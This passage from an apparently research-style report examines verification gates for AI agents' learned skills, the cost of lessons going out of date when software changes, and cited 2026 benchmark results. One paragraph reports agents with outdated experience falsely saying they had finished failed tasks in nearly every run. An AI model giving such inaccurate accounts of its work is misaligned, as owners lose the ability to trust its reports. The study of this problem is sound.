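Huang and Huang provide a small demonstration program that turns a single successful tool call into a skill, tests it on similar tasks with known answers, and saves the record. Their evaluation plan includes a measure that combines how many verified skills the agent gains with how often it reuses them. But they report no results, including for the gate's error rates, delay or cost. They warn that useful skills may never take effect if the stated requirements for using them are too strict.

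### When the world changes during the test

A slow gate can approve a lesson that was true when the test began but is already out of date. If the relevant software has a 2% chance of changing in each round, the chance that it changes during a test of $d$ rounds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^d.$$

This is about 10% for a five-round test and 40% for a 25-round test. The gate might not detect the change, because its saved tests may still describe the old software.

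A search found no experiment that measured this effect by varying a real gate's delay while the agent's environment changed. *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists the problem as unsolved and notes that existing systems remove old skills but don't update the verifier.

There is good evidence, however, of how much an outdated lesson hurts performance. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models operate a simple calendar, task list and mail client. Each agent first completed a task, then attempted a similar one after an unannounced change. For example, the calendar might rename its "attendees" field to "guests" and silently ignore the old name. The table shows how often the agents completed the second task.

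| Agent's experience | Documentation incomplete | Documentation complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Current | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

A program had confirmed that every earlier task succeeded, so approving the lesson would have been reasonable for a gate that tested it before the change.

With incomplete documentation, a current lesson adds 37 points and an outdated one subtracts 40, so a lesson is worth using only if it has at least a 52% chance of still being true. If the chance of change is 2% per round, a lesson stays above that threshold for about 32 rounds after it was last confirmed. With complete documentation, a current lesson adds at most 12 points and an outdated one subtracts at least 39, so the limit falls to about 13 rounds. These limits are this report's calculations from the paper's results. Both count from the last confirmation, so a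 long test leaves fewer rounds in which the lesson is worth using.

Owners can't rely on the agent to report the problem. With complete documentation, in 347 of the 348 failed runs using outdated experience, the agent ended by saying it had finished the task. Telling agents the software had changed barely helped. Having them check the result afterwards worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

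Despite these losses, an agent in a changing environment can still benefit from learning. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments, with 26 unannounced changes. Every model did better when it kept its experience between tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, scored 73 out of 100 with its experience and 22 without it. But even the best model had correctly recorded less than 38% of the necessary updates after the first task that a change affected.

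Keeping experience can also help an agent adapt. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which changes the commands that agents must use, memory reduced outdated commands from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but increased them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Probation has an advantage here because it tests a lesson in the current environment. But the tasks may also change during the trial, a problem *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises for ordinary machine-learning systems. If the billing agent uses a new lesson in a quiet month and compares the results with those from an earlier, busy month, the lesson will look better than it is. Running the old and new versions of the agent over the same period avoids this mistake.

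An experimenter could measure the harm from a slow gate by varying its delay and recording how long an agent takes to notice a change, how many steps it needs to recover, and how long outdated errors last. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends these measures for studies of change. Meanwhile, the billing agent's owner could rerun one relevant task with each approved lesson just before it takes effect. A single run could reveal that the calendar no longer has an "attendees" field, though it would not prove that the lesson helps.
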